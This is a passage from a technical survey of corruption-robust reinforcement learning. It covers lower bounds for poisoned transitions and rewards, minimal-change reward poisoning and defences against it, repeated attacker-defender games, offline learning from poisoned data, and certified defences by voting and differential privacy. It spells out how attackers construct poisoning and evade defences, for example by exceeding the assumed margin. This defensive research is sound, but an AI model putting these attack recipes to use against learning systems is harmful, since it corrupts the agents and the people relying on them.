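In this problem, each episode starts in a waiting state. At every step the learner stays there with probability 1 − 1/H and otherwise moves to a decision state, whatever it does. In the decision state it chooses among d actions. One action leads to the goal with probability 3/4, and each of the others does so with probability 1/4. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. The best action depends on the step at which the learner arrives, and knowing the best action for step 3 doesn't help the learner find the one for step 4, so it faces a separate bandit problem for each arrival step.

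The attacker acts only when the learner picks the best action, and lowers the chance of reaching the goal from 3/4 to 1/4. In the measure Ye and colleagues use, each such change counts as 2 toward the attacker's budget C, so the attacker can hide the best action C/2 times. Until the budget runs out, all d actions look the same to the learner. As in a bandit with a strong adversary, this causes a loss of order dC at each of the H − 2 steps counted in the proof.

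With ten steps, five actions and C = 1,000, the bound is 500. The theorem then requires about 140,000 episodes, because the learner reaches the decision state at a given step only about once every 27 episodes.

The factor H depends on how Ye and colleagues count corruption. Their C limits the changes at each step separately, so the attacker has a full budget of C for each step. If C instead limited the total across all steps, the lower bound from this construction would be of order dC, the same as in a bandit. Long episodes therefore hurt the learner mainly because each added step gives the attacker another budget of C.

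The argument also works for reward poisoning. Suppose the decision state directly gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 for the best action and 1/4 for the others. An attacker can make the best action look like the others by lowering its average reward to 1/4, a change of 1/2 each time. If the attacker has a separate budget of C for each step, the loss is again of order HdC.

The figure of 2 per change comes from measuring corruption by the largest relative change in the probability of any next state. This measure weights rare events heavily. If an attacker raises the probability of some next state from 0.001 to 0.01, the change counts as 9, although it affects fewer than one visit in 100. The attacker in this model also can't send the learner to a next state that would have zero probability without corruption.

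### Which learners can be run

The table omits logarithms and factors of S, A, H and d. C stands for each paper's own measure of corruption, so algorithms with similar bounds may tolerate different attacks. "Both" means rewards and transitions.

| Result | Setting | False data | Adversary | Knowledge of C | Regret bound | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, Huang and Luo | Tabular | Rewards | Weak | Not needed | min(G, √T) + C | Efficient |
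| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | Tabular | Both | Weak | Not needed | (1 + C) min(G, √T) + C² | Efficient |
| Chen and colleagues | Tabular | Both | Weak | Not needed | √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) | Grows with the number of policies |
| Chen and colleagues | Tabular | Both | Strong | Not needed | √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)² | Grows with the number of policies |
| Wei and colleagues | Tabular | Both | Weak | Not needed | min(1/Δ, √T) + C | Efficient |
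| Wei and colleagues | Linear | Both | Weak | Not needed | Up to √T + √(CT) | Efficient |
| Wei and colleagues | Linear | Both | Weak | Not needed | √T + C | Inefficient |
| *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* | Nonlinear | Both | Strong | Upper limit | √T + C | Efficient if the weighted regression is |
| Ye and colleagues | Learned transition model | Transitions | Strong | Upper limit | √T + C | Searches all candidate models |

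For a small tabular problem and a weak adversary, COBE is the strongest method a designer could run. Chen and colleagues' method needs little data, but its running time grows with the number of policies, which is already about 10^15 in the ten-state example. For a strong adversary and many states, uncertainty weighting is the most practical option, though the designer must choose a tolerance for C.

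With nonlinear functions, the weights are hard to calculate because the learner has to find the largest disagreement between functions that still fit the data. Ye and colleagues suggest a shortcut for their own method, in which the learner trains several transition models from different random starting points and treats the variation in their predictions as its uncertainty. In the linear case, this variation estimates the quantity that the proof uses. For other models, the regret theorem doesn't cover the shortcut, and Ye and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

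The evidence for these learners comes from proofs rather than experiments, and the proofs omit constants that could determine whether a guarantee is meaningful in a particular task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ran experiments on simulated control tasks but didn't test any of these defences.

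## Can a defender exploit the attacker's wish to change as little as possible?

A defender can exploit this wish, because the smallest change that makes a target policy look best leaves a recognisable pattern in the poisoned rewards. Banihashem and colleagues use this pattern to prove a lower bound on the true return. The bound holds however much the attacker changes the rewards, unlike regret bounds that grow with C. However, it holds only if the attacker makes the smallest change and the defender knows how the attacker measures it.

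### The smallest change that works

The agent learns offline. It receives a table with a reward for every state-action pair, together with the correct transition probabilities, and calculates a policy from them. The attacker knows the true table R and replaces it with a poisoned table $\hat R$. It wants a deterministic target policy π† to beat every other deterministic policy by a margin of at least ε, so it solves

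$$\min_{\hat R}\; \|\hat R - R\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\rho^{\,\pi^\dagger} \ge \hat\rho^{\,\pi} + \varepsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

Here $\hat\rho^{\,\pi}$ is the score of π on the poisoned rewards, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared changes. The attacker only has to compare the target policy with its neighbours, which differ from it in a single state, because a policy that beats all its neighbours by ε beats every other policy by ε. With 20 states and five actions, this leaves 80 constraints instead of about 95 trillion.

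The problem has a solution only if the target policy visits every state. Otherwise the target has a neighbour that differs from it only in a state the target never visits, so the two policies have the same score whatever the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state, which guarantees a solution for any target.

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with true rewards of 1 and 0. The attacker wants the agent to choose the second action, so it must make that action's reward higher by a margin of ε = 0.1. This takes a total change of 1.1. Splitting the change equally between the two rewards gives the smallest sum of squares, so the agent sees rewards of 0.45 and 0.55.

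Each change to a table entry counts once toward this attacker's total change, however often the agent later uses that entry, whereas an attacker on a bandit learner adds to its total in every round it alters. Raising the target's reward therefore adds as much to the total as lowering another reward by the same amount.

### Working back to the true rewards

A defender who sees 0.45 and 0.55, and knows that ε is 0.1, can solve the attacker's problem backwards. The attacker moved both rewards by the same amount in opposite directions and stopped as soon as the margin reached 0.1. The true rewards must therefore have been

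$$(0.45 + \alpha,\; 0.55 - \alpha) \quad\text{for some } \alpha \ge 0.$$

In the example α is 0.55, but the defender can't know this. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its true return is

$$0.45\,p + 0.55\,(1-p) + \alpha\,(2p - 1).$$

The first two terms are the return on the poisoned rewards. If p is below one half, the last term is negative and falls without limit as α increases, so the agent has no guarantee. If p is at least one half, the worst case is α = 0, and the guaranteed return is 0.55 − 0.1p. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the defended agent plays each action half the time and earns 0.5 whatever α is. An undefended agent would play the second action and earn 0.

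With more actions, the defender suspects every action whose observed reward is exactly ε below the target's. It can trust the reward of any action further below, because an attacker who had lowered that reward would have stopped at a gap of ε. Banihashem and colleagues give an example with seven actions and ε = 1, in which the best action earns 10, another earns 9 and the target earns 3. The attack lowers the 10 and the 9 to 7, raises the target to 8 and leaves the other four actions unchanged. The defence picks at random among the three altered actions. Their average is 22/3 under both the true and the poisoned rewards, because the attacker added to the target exactly what it took from the other two. On average, the agent therefore earns about 2.7 less than the best action, whereas without a defence it would earn 7 less.

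In a task with several states, write π†{s;a} for the neighbour that takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target. A pair (s,a) is suspect if this neighbour trails the target by exactly ε on the poisoned rewards. The true table must then have the form

$$R = \hat R + \sum_{\text{suspect }(s,a)} \alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\right), \qquad \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0,$$

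where ψ is the occupancy measure. The attacker has in effect moved reward from the pairs that a suspect neighbour visits more often to those that the target visits more often. Weighting these rewards by a policy's occupancy measure gives its true score:

$$\rho^{\pi} = \hat\rho^{\,\pi} + \sum_{\text{suspect }(s,a)} \alpha_{s,a}\,\big\langle \psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger},\, \psi^{\pi} \big\rangle.$$

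The angle brackets multiply two tables entry by entry and add up the results. If any bracket is negative, a large enough α makes the true score arbitrarily low. The defender therefore requires every bracket to be at least zero, then maximises the poisoned score:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \langle \psi, \hat R\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\langle \psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger},\, \psi \big\rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for every suspect }(s,a).$$

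The candidates ψ are the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. These are the non-negative tables in which the time spent in each state matches the inflow from the starting distribution and from other states. These conditions are linear, so a standard linear programming solver can find the best ψ. The defence policy takes action a in state s with probability ψ(s,a) divided by the sum of ψ over all actions in s.

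A solution always exists, because a policy that never takes the target's actions has no overlap with the target's occupancy measure, so it satisfies every constraint. The defence policy's true score is at least its poisoned score, and no other policy has a higher guaranteed score. For a chain of 100 states, computing the defence took 1.8 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and computing the attack took 0.13 seconds.

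*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) studies a game adapted from this one and proves that it makes no difference who moves first. In the example, if the agent could see the true rewards before choosing, the worst plausible rewards would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the agent would again earn 0.5. For a finite table, the result about move order also follows from the classical minimax theorem, because a score is linear in the occupancy measure. The paper instead shows that a continuous path connects any two policies, and that the return along it never falls below the lower of their two returns, whatever the rewards. It also proves that the policies above any given return form a connected set for a class of large neural networks, which the classical argument doesn't cover.

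### How much of the loss the defence prevents

A floor on true return may be low, and it doesn't show whether the agent does better than it would by following the target. The 2021 version of the paper compares the two losses. Let L(π) be the true score of the best policy minus that of π, and let d be the poisoned score that the defence gives up compared with the target. If actions don't affect transitions, Banihashem and colleagues prove that

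$$L(\pi_D) \le \max\left\{\, d,\;\; \tfrac12\big(L(\pi^\dagger) + \varepsilon\big) + d - \varepsilon \right\}.$$

In the one-state example, the target loses 1 and d is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. The bound is 0.55 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is what the defended agent loses.

No defence can improve on the factor of one half in general. Suppose many actions are suspect, but the attacker mainly lowered the reward of one of them by α and raised the target's by α. Playing the target loses about 2α. A defender who doesn't know which suspect the attacker lowered can give each only a small probability, so they gain little from the right one and still lose about α, half as much as by playing the target.

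However, a defender with only one suspect can do much better. If the agent in the example always played the first action, it would earn 1 and never lose more than 0.1, whatever α is. The max-min defence doesn't select this policy because its guaranteed return is 0.45 instead of 0.5. The policy it does select guarantees 0.05 more, but its loss grows without limit as α increases. A designer who cares about regret should therefore prefer a different objective here, and Banihashem and colleagues themselves suggest studying the loss relative to the best policy.

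The bound weakens quickly when actions affect later states. Let β be the largest effect that changing the target's action in one state can have on the share of time spent in any state, and let m be the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If β is at most m², the factor of one half becomes

$$\frac{1 + 2\beta/m^2}{2 + \beta/m^2}.$$

It reaches 1 at β = m², where the bound no longer guarantees any improvement over the target. With nine states, m is at most 1/9, so β can't exceed about 0.012. This version of the bound therefore covers only tasks in which a single action hardly changes where the agent goes.

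Banihashem and colleagues also prove a more general version with a condition that the defender can check directly. For every suspect pair, the bracket $\langle \psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}, \psi \rangle$ must be at least as large for the defence policy as for the target. If the condition fails for even one pair, no bound relative to the target is possible. As α for that pair grows, the target's true score rises faster than the defence's, so for any δ, some true rewards consistent with the poisoned table make the defence lose at least δ more than the target. The floor on true return still holds in these cases, but the agent would have done better by following the target policy.

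### Results in simulated tasks

The simplest test with several states is a chain of four. On the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34, the attacker's target policy scores −0.42 and the defence scores 0.03, so the defence recovers a little over half of the score lost to the attack. The defence also scores 0.03 on the poisoned rewards, so the floor equals its true score here.

Banihashem and colleagues also tested the defence on a navigation task with nine states and two actions, and on a grid world with 18 states and four actions. In both, each move fails with probability 0.1 and sends the agent to a random state. In the navigation task, the best policy scores 0.45 and the attacker's target policy scores −0.26. In the grid world, they score −0.70 and −1.75. They varied the attacker's margin and the defender's assumed upper limit on it between 0.1 and 0.9. Whenever the limit was at least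 as high as the margin, the defence's policy scored clearly better than the target policy.

They then added random noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, either before or after the attack, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The defence still beat the target on average, but noise added after the attack did more harm because it destroys the exact ties that identify the suspects.

In the seven-action example, suppose noise turns the two altered rewards of 7 into 7.01 and 6.99. The defence then treats only the first as possibly altered and picks at random between that action and the target. Its true return is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5, but its return on the observed rewards is about 7.5, so the guarantee fails. In the experiments, the defence normally treated two margins as equal if they differed by at most 0.0001. Raising this tolerance to 0.1 made it more robust to noise, but without noise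 it sometimes performed worse because it also treated actions the attacker had not altered as suspect. Any agent that estimates its rewards from data faces this kind of noise, and Banihashem and colleagues leave open how to choose the tolerance.

### When the defender misjudges the margin

A defender rarely knows ε and has to assume an upper limit on it, $\varepsilon_D$. If an attack has changed the rewards and the limit is high enough, the defender can read ε from the poisoned rewards, because it equals the smallest margin by which the target beats a neighbour. The defender then computes the same policy as if it had known ε from the start. But unpoisoned rewards can also have a small margin. The table shows four cases for the one-state problem.

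| Case | True rewards | Observed rewards | Assumed limit | Defence plays | True return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with ε = 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.2 | Each action half the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attack with ε = 0.3 | 1 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.2 | Second action | 0 | 1 |
| No attack | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.2 | Each action half the time | 0.5 | 0.55 |
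| No attack | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.05 | Second action | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the limit is too low, the defence treats the rewards as untouched and follows the target, so all protection disappears at once. Setting the limit too high makes an agent that nobody attacked give up reward needlessly.

An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. In the example, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the size of the change by 18 per cent, from 0.78 to 0.92, and doubles the agent's loss from 0.5 to 1. The defender can prevent this by setting no limit, but then an unattacked agent always mixes its best action with the runner-up, however large the gap between their rewards. With genuine rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, it would lose 0.4 in every round.

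Even without a limit, the defence fails against an attacker who makes more than the smallest change. Suppose the example has a third action with a true reward of 0. The smallest attack still produces 0.45 and 0.55 for the first two actions and leaves the third at 0. If the attacker instead reports 0.3 for the best action, 0.55 for the target and 0.45 for the third action, the defence treats the third action as suspect instead of the best one. It mixes the third action with the target and earns 0, although its return on the poisoned rewards is 0.5. This attack changes the table by 1.00 instead of 0.78, or 28 per cent more, and removes both the protection and the guarantee.

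### Knowing how the attacker measures change

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes. Banihashem and colleagues also examined what the defender can do with other knowledge of the quantity the attacker minimises.

| What the defender knows about the cost | Is a floor on true return possible? | Computing the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared changes | Yes | Efficient |
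| Sum of absolute changes | Yes | Efficient |
| One of the p-norms with finite p, but not which | Yes | NP-hard |
| Largest single change | Not for every poisoned table | NP-hard |
| Nothing | No | Not applicable |

The measures in the first two rows belong to a family called the p-norms. In the last row, the attacker might not care how much it changes, so every true table is possible and no guarantee exists, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. An attacker who minimises only the largest single change can make many smaller changes without increasing that maximum, and these can erase the information the defender needs.

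For the row with an unknown p, a policy still has a guarantee if it never takes the target's action in any state and otherwise maximises the poisoned score. With a single state, this is because an attacker who minimises the change by any of these measures never raises the reward of a non-target action, so each of those actions is worth at least as much as it appears to be. In the one-state example, this policy plays the first action, which guarantees 0.45 and actually earns 1. It would lose 0.1 if nobody had attacked.

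McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, object that it is unrealistic to assume the victim knows the attacker's exact algorithm, and that nobody can compute the defence efficiently. The second objection is wrong for the first two rows of the table, but the first is harder to dismiss. The hotel chain pays for each click it fakes or suppresses, so its cost depends on how often each ad appears, which no norm of the reward table measures.

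Some attackers have no target policy. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who corrupts a fixed share of the rewards and tries only to lower the agent's return. Such an attacker has no reason to stop at a particular margin, so the defender has no ties to look for.

### A repeated game

An attacker and a defender who meet repeatedly can learn from each other. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a game of T rounds, each with a new table of true rewards. The attacker picks a margin $\varepsilon_t$ and poisons the table. At the same time, the defender picks a parameter $\theta_t$, its guess at the margin, and uses it to compute a policy from the poisoned table. Afterwards the attacker sees the policy, the parameter and the probabilities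 with which the defender chose the parameter, while the defender sees only the true score of its own policy. The attacker has an unlimited budget and chooses its margins with a no-regret algorithm.

The defender thus receives a verified result after every round, which the defender in the one-shot problem never gets. The algorithm Exp3-DARP treats each possible parameter as an action in a bandit problem and uses these scores as the rewards for Exp3. With D parameters to choose from, its regret is at most of order

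$$\sqrt{T D \ln D},$$

and no algorithm with the same feedback can improve on order $\sqrt{TD}$. With 20 parameters and 10,000 rounds, these expressions are about 770 and 450. If the defender could see the whole true table and the attacker's probabilities after each round, the lower bound would still be of order $\sqrt{T\log D}$, or about 170. The true rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, so better feedback about the past doesn't remove the dependence on $\sqrt T$.

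The defender can achieve lower regret if it gets this better feedback and the true tables are independent draws from one distribution. A second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, averages past results to estimate how well each parameter performs against each margin, and predicts that the attacker will choose its next margin much as it chose the last one. The algorithm's regret depends on how quickly the attacker changes its behaviour. The regret is of order log T against a fixed margin, $T^{1/4}$ against an attacker who uses Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, and $T^{1/3}$ against a broader class of no-regret attackers, ignoring logarithmic factors in the last two cases.

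Nika and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed parameter in hindsight, not the best policy. If the one-state example came up 10,000 times, a defender who always guessed the right margin would have zero regret but still lose 5,000 compared with playing the best action. The total loss is the regret plus the loss of the best fixed defence, which can grow in proportion to T.

The comparison also keeps the attacker's margins fixed at those from the actual game. An adaptive attacker might have chosen different margins if the defender had used the better parameter from the start. Low regret therefore means only that the defender chose well for the margins that occurred, not that it chose well against this attacker.

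By this standard, simpler defences can have regret proportional to T. One is to trust the poisoned table. Another is to ignore the table and learn only from past true rewards, which can fail even if nobody attacks, because only the current table contains information about the current round. A third is to use both sources without knowing the attack method, which can fail if the attacker can switch between two methods. The benchmark has an advantage in this third case, since it can depend on which method the attacker used in each round.

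In the navigation task, Nika and colleagues let the attacker and defender each choose a parameter from 20 values between 0 and 0.95. Over 10,000 rounds with arbitrarily changing rewards, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds for both an undefended agent and a defence with its parameter fixed at 0.5. An Exp3 learner that treated each of the 512 possible policies as an action improved only late in the run. Exp3-DARP, which had only 20 parameter values to compare, learned much faster. When the rewards came from a fixed distribution, OMDUCB-DARP settled in fewer than 100 rounds.

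The fixed defence is a weak comparison, however. In this experiment it treats 0.5 as the attacker's exact margin, while Banihashem and colleagues treat their parameter as an upper limit and read the actual margin from the table. Against this attack, a defence with a high enough limit already computes the right policy whenever the attacker has changed the rewards, so the main thing left to learn is whether an attack took place. Learning the parameter should matter more for attacks whose settings cannot be read from the table.

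Nika and colleagues leave open the case in which the attacker sees the defender's parameter before choosing its own. McMahan and colleagues study this order of moves as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then finds the most damaging response. The attacker can compute that response in polynomial time because it can treat a fixed victim as part of its environment. The defender's problem is NP-hard in general, but it becomes tractable for policies that depend only on the current state if the attacker can't falsify the agent's observations of that state.

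Their solution needs only a list of the manipulations the attacker could make without raising suspicion, not the assumption of minimal change. But it protects a policy that stays fixed during the attack, and it treats the altered rewards as the agent's actual rewards. It therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the true return of an agent that learns from those altered rewards.

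## What can be guaranteed when the agent learns from a fixed, partly poisoned dataset?

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can come close to the best policy that the data cover well, provided false records are rare compared with the genuine records of that policy's actions. Poisoning is harder to recover from offline than online because the agent can't retry doubtful actions and correct its estimates with new data, as online learners such as BARBAR do.

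### Coverage

Coverage describes how often a dataset contains the states and actions a policy would use. Suppose the ad platform has a log of 10,000 page views and must use it to choose one ad to show permanently. The true click rates are again 0.06 for the shoe ad and 0.04 for the hotel ad. The table compares two logs of the same size.

| | 5,000 views of each ad | 1,000 shoe views, 9,000 hotel views |
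|---|---|---|
| Genuine clicks on the shoe ad | 300 | 60 |
| Genuine clicks on the hotel ad | 200 | 360 |
| Shoe clicks an attacker must erase to make the hotel ad look better | 101 | 21 |

The second log is easier to poison because each false record has more influence on the shoe ad's average. In general, if an action makes up a share ν of the data, an attacker who alters a share ε of all records, all of them for that action, can move its average reward by ε/ν.

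Full coverage means that the dataset contains some information about everything. Its measure, ξ, is the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair has, if each pair has its own feature. With shared features, ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the data's feature covariance matrix, which shows how much information there is in the least explored direction. Partial coverage concerns only one policy π, and its measure is

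$$\kappa = \max_{s,a} \frac{\psi^{\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)},$$

where $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of its steps that π spends on a pair and $\nu(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. In the second log, ξ is 0.1. Always showing the shoe ad has a κ of 10, and always showing the hotel ad has a κ of 1.1.

### The error that more data cannot remove

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and replaces up to a share ε of its transitions with arbitrary ones. They proved that in linear MDPs with d features and episodes of H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than order

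$$dH\varepsilon$$

compared with the best policy.

To see why, take 20 states and five actions, which gives 100 state-action pairs and d = 100. At least one pair makes up no more than 1 per cent of the data. If the attacker alters one record in 1,000, all from this pair, it can move the pair's average reward by 0.1. Suppose the pair's observed reward is 0.6 and a rival action's true reward is 0.55. The pair's true reward may be 0.6 or 0.5, and the learner cannot tell which from the data. Whichever action it chooses, it loses 0.05 in one of the two cases. Over an episode of ten steps, the loss can reach 0.5.

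A larger dataset doesn't help, because the number of false records grows with it. The designers can't fix this by choosing in advance how often to sample each pair, because some pair must still make up at most 1/d of the data. If d is at least 1/ε, the attacker can replace every record of that pair, and no useful guarantee remains.

This lower bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and knows only how often the data collector samples each pair, not the actual records. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with robustly estimating a single average, where the error need not grow with the number of dimensions. An offline learner has to estimate many separate rewards, and the attacker can use all its false records on one of them.

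If only a few of the d features affect the outcome, a smaller number might replace d in such bounds. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) studies this case and contains proofs but no experiments.

To match the lower bound, Zhang and colleagues use least-squares value iteration, the method behind LSVI-UCB, with a regression method that tolerates a share of false data. With full coverage, the error that remains however large the dataset becomes is at most of order

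$$\frac{H^3\varepsilon}{\xi},$$

if the noise in the rewards is no larger than H. The best possible ξ is 1/d, which makes this $dH^3\varepsilon$ and leaves a gap of only H² to the lower bound.

With d = 100, ten steps per episode and one false record in 10,000, the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 10, ignoring constants. An episode's expected total reward can't exceed 10, so the upper bound guarantees nothing in this case.

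Zhang and colleagues' algorithm withstands attackers who replace whole transitions, so it also withstands those who change only rewards. Restricting the attacker to rewards can't remove the factor d, because the lower bound holds even under that restriction.

### Partial coverage and the need to know ε

Few real datasets cover everything. A hospital's records, for instance, contain almost no treatments that doctors consider dangerous. Offline learners therefore use pessimism, the opposite of the optimism in UCB. They subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each action's estimated value, so that they avoid actions with little data. Zhang and colleagues designed a penalty that also allows for corruption. If each pair has its own feature, the part due to corruption is of order

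$$H\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\nu(s,a)}}.$$

With this penalty, the learner's remaining loss compared with any policy that the data cover is at most of order

$$H^2 d\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon},$$

where κ is that policy's own coverage measure. The learner doesn't need to know κ. Even if the best policy is missing from the data, the guarantee applies to the best policy that the data do cover. However, the square root makes the bound weaker for small ε. Reducing the number of false records by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of ten.

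A simulation suggests the penalty is larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an earlier penalty proportional to ε instead of √ε, using a million samples with three features and 1 per cent corruption. With good coverage, the earlier penalty was close to the largest error an attacker could cause, but it rose steeply as data in one direction became scarce. The new penalty stayed moderate throughout, though it was looser with good coverage. A penalty that is tight under both good and poor coverage would probably improve the bound.

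*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures corruption by its total amount ζ over n episodes instead of by the share of false records. It adapts uncertainty weighting, calculating the weights for the whole dataset by repeated approximation. The method also applies to nonlinear functions, with a bound that depends on how well the data cover the problem. In linear MDPs, the part of the error due to corruption is of order dζ/n, which matches the known lower bound. With d = 100, ζ = 100 and 100,000 episodes, dζ/n is 0.1. This term falls in proportion to the corruption, unlike the bound with √ε.

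The penalty that Zhang and colleagues use depends on ε, so the designer has to supply its value or a close upper limit. They proved that this requirement is unavoidable without full coverage. Suppose a log has 10,000 records. Action A appears in 100 of them, each with a reward of 1. Action B appears in the other 9,900, with an average reward of 0.5. Two explanations fit the log equally well.

| | True reward of A | True reward of B | κ of the best action |
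|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| The attacker altered all 100 records of A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.01 |

A learner that does well on every clean dataset must choose A, so it loses 0.5 if the second explanation is true, even though the data cover B almost perfectly. A learner that allows for 1 per cent corruption can choose B instead. It then loses 0.5 if nobody attacked, but that loss is within the guarantee because κε is 1 for A.

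With full coverage, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs no penalty and doesn't need to know ε, provided the regression method doesn't either. This is consistent with the example, where ξ equals ε and the full-coverage bound therefore guarantees nothing. An online learner could avoid the problem by trying A and B equally often, so the attacker couldn't replace most of the data on A with so few changes. This is partly why COBE doesn't need to know C against a weak adversary, while an offline learner needs an estimate of the corruption from another source.

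### Splitting the data and taking a vote

COPA, the method of Wu and colleagues, limits the attacker's influence by dividing the trajectories into parts, training one policy on each part, and choosing every action by a vote among these policies. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents. Adding or removing one trajectory therefore affects only one policy, however large the trajectory's false rewards are.

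If we treat each page view in the second log as a trajectory and divide the log into 50 equal parts, each part has about 20 views of the shoe ad and 180 of the hotel ad. With so few shoe views, chance has a large effect, and on average only about 30 of the 50 policies choose the shoe ad. The vote is then 30 to 20.

Each policy the attacker controls can take one vote from the shoe ad and give it to the hotel ad, which reduces the lead by two. After five such changes the vote is 25 to 25. COPA breaks ties by a fixed order of actions. If the shoe ad comes first in that order, it still wins, and the certificate covers five changes. If the hotel ad comes first, the certificate covers only four. In general, the number of changes that the vote for action a withstands is

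$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{a' \neq a}\left(n_{a'} + \mathbf{1}[a' \text{ precedes } a]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes for a, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise.

Wu and colleagues count replacing a trajectory as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new trajectory may be assigned to a different part of the dataset. A certificate for five changes therefore covers only two replacements. Reward poisoning can be easier to withstand. In the experiments on Atari games, the assignment rule adds up the pixel values of the frames and ignores rewards, so a trajectory with false rewards stays in its original part. It affects one policy instead of two, and the same vote withstands five such trajectories.

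Splitting the data can also make a learner more fragile. Many parts of the log contain only one shoe click, and erasing it changes that part's vote. An attacker can therefore reverse the overall vote by erasing five or six clicks, whereas a learner that compares click rates in the undivided log withstands 20 erasures. The advantage of voting is that counting the votes gives a guarantee for any training algorithm, while nobody can readily calculate how many false records it would take to change the action of a neural network trained on all the data.

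Wu and colleagues also combine the policies' votes over several recent states. In their example with six policies, the vote in the current state is 3 to 3, and a single change can reverse it. Over the last seven states the vote is 36 to 6, and the choice withstands two changes. This helps in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, where the right action is usually the same from one moment to the next. But in Highway, a simulated driving task, voting over four states lowered the average return from 29.1 to 13.4 when there was no attack.

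The table gives results for votes in single states, using 50 parts and DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm. Breakout is also an Atari game, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle.

| Environment | Changes withstood, average over states | Clean return, one policy trained on all data | Clean return, 50 policies voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
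| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The loss in Breakout is uncertain because the single policy's return varied greatly between runs. The certificates are small compared with the datasets, which contain 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout. With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote withstands at most 25 changes, however much data each part contains. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit, but each policy then learns from less data.

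### From certified actions to a certified return

If the environment is deterministic and every action in an episode is certified against five changes, five changes can't affect that episode's return. But a single close vote, for example just before the ball reaches the paddle in Breakout, removes this guarantee for the whole episode.

COPA can still certify a minimum return by examining what would happen if such a vote chose a different action. For a given number of changes, it works out which actions could win in each state, follows every resulting course of the game, and takes the lowest return. The search requires a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state. The number of possible courses also grows so fast that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Without poisoning, the returns over these short stretches were only 4 and 2, so the certified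 minimums are little guide to performance in a full game.

When the policies vote over several states, finding the exact set of actions that could win is NP-complete, so COPA uses a larger set that contains all of them. The resulting minimum is still valid, but it may be lower than necessary.

### Hiding each trajectory's influence with noise

Liu and colleagues limit the attacker's influence with differential privacy, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If no single trajectory noticeably affects the trained policy, a false one can't do much damage.

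In each training step, the algorithm draws a random sample of trajectories and calculates how each one alone would change the policy's parameters. It shrinks any change longer than a set limit to that limit, averages the results and adds random noise. At noise level 2, the standard deviation of the noise is twice the largest effect that one trajectory can have on the average. Extreme false rewards don't help the attacker, because the algorithm limits their effect before averaging.

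Differential privacy then limits how much poisoning can change the probability of any outcome of training. Suppose that altering r trajectories can raise the probability of any set of policies by at most a factor of $e^{\lambda}$, plus a small allowance δ′. If returns lie between 0 and $J_{\max}$, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \ge e^{-\lambda}\left(J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\max}\,\delta'\right).$$

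With a clean return of 80 out of 100, δ′ = 0.001 and λ = 0.5, the poisoned return is at least 48.5. With λ = 1, this lower bound falls to 29.4. The bound falls as more trajectories are altered, because λ grows with their number.

This calculation gives a rather loose bound on the effect of many training steps. Liu and colleagues obtained much better certificates from the same training with Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the accumulated effect more tightly. For Freeway at noise level 2, the average number of altered trajectories an action withstands rose from 0.7 to 58.7.

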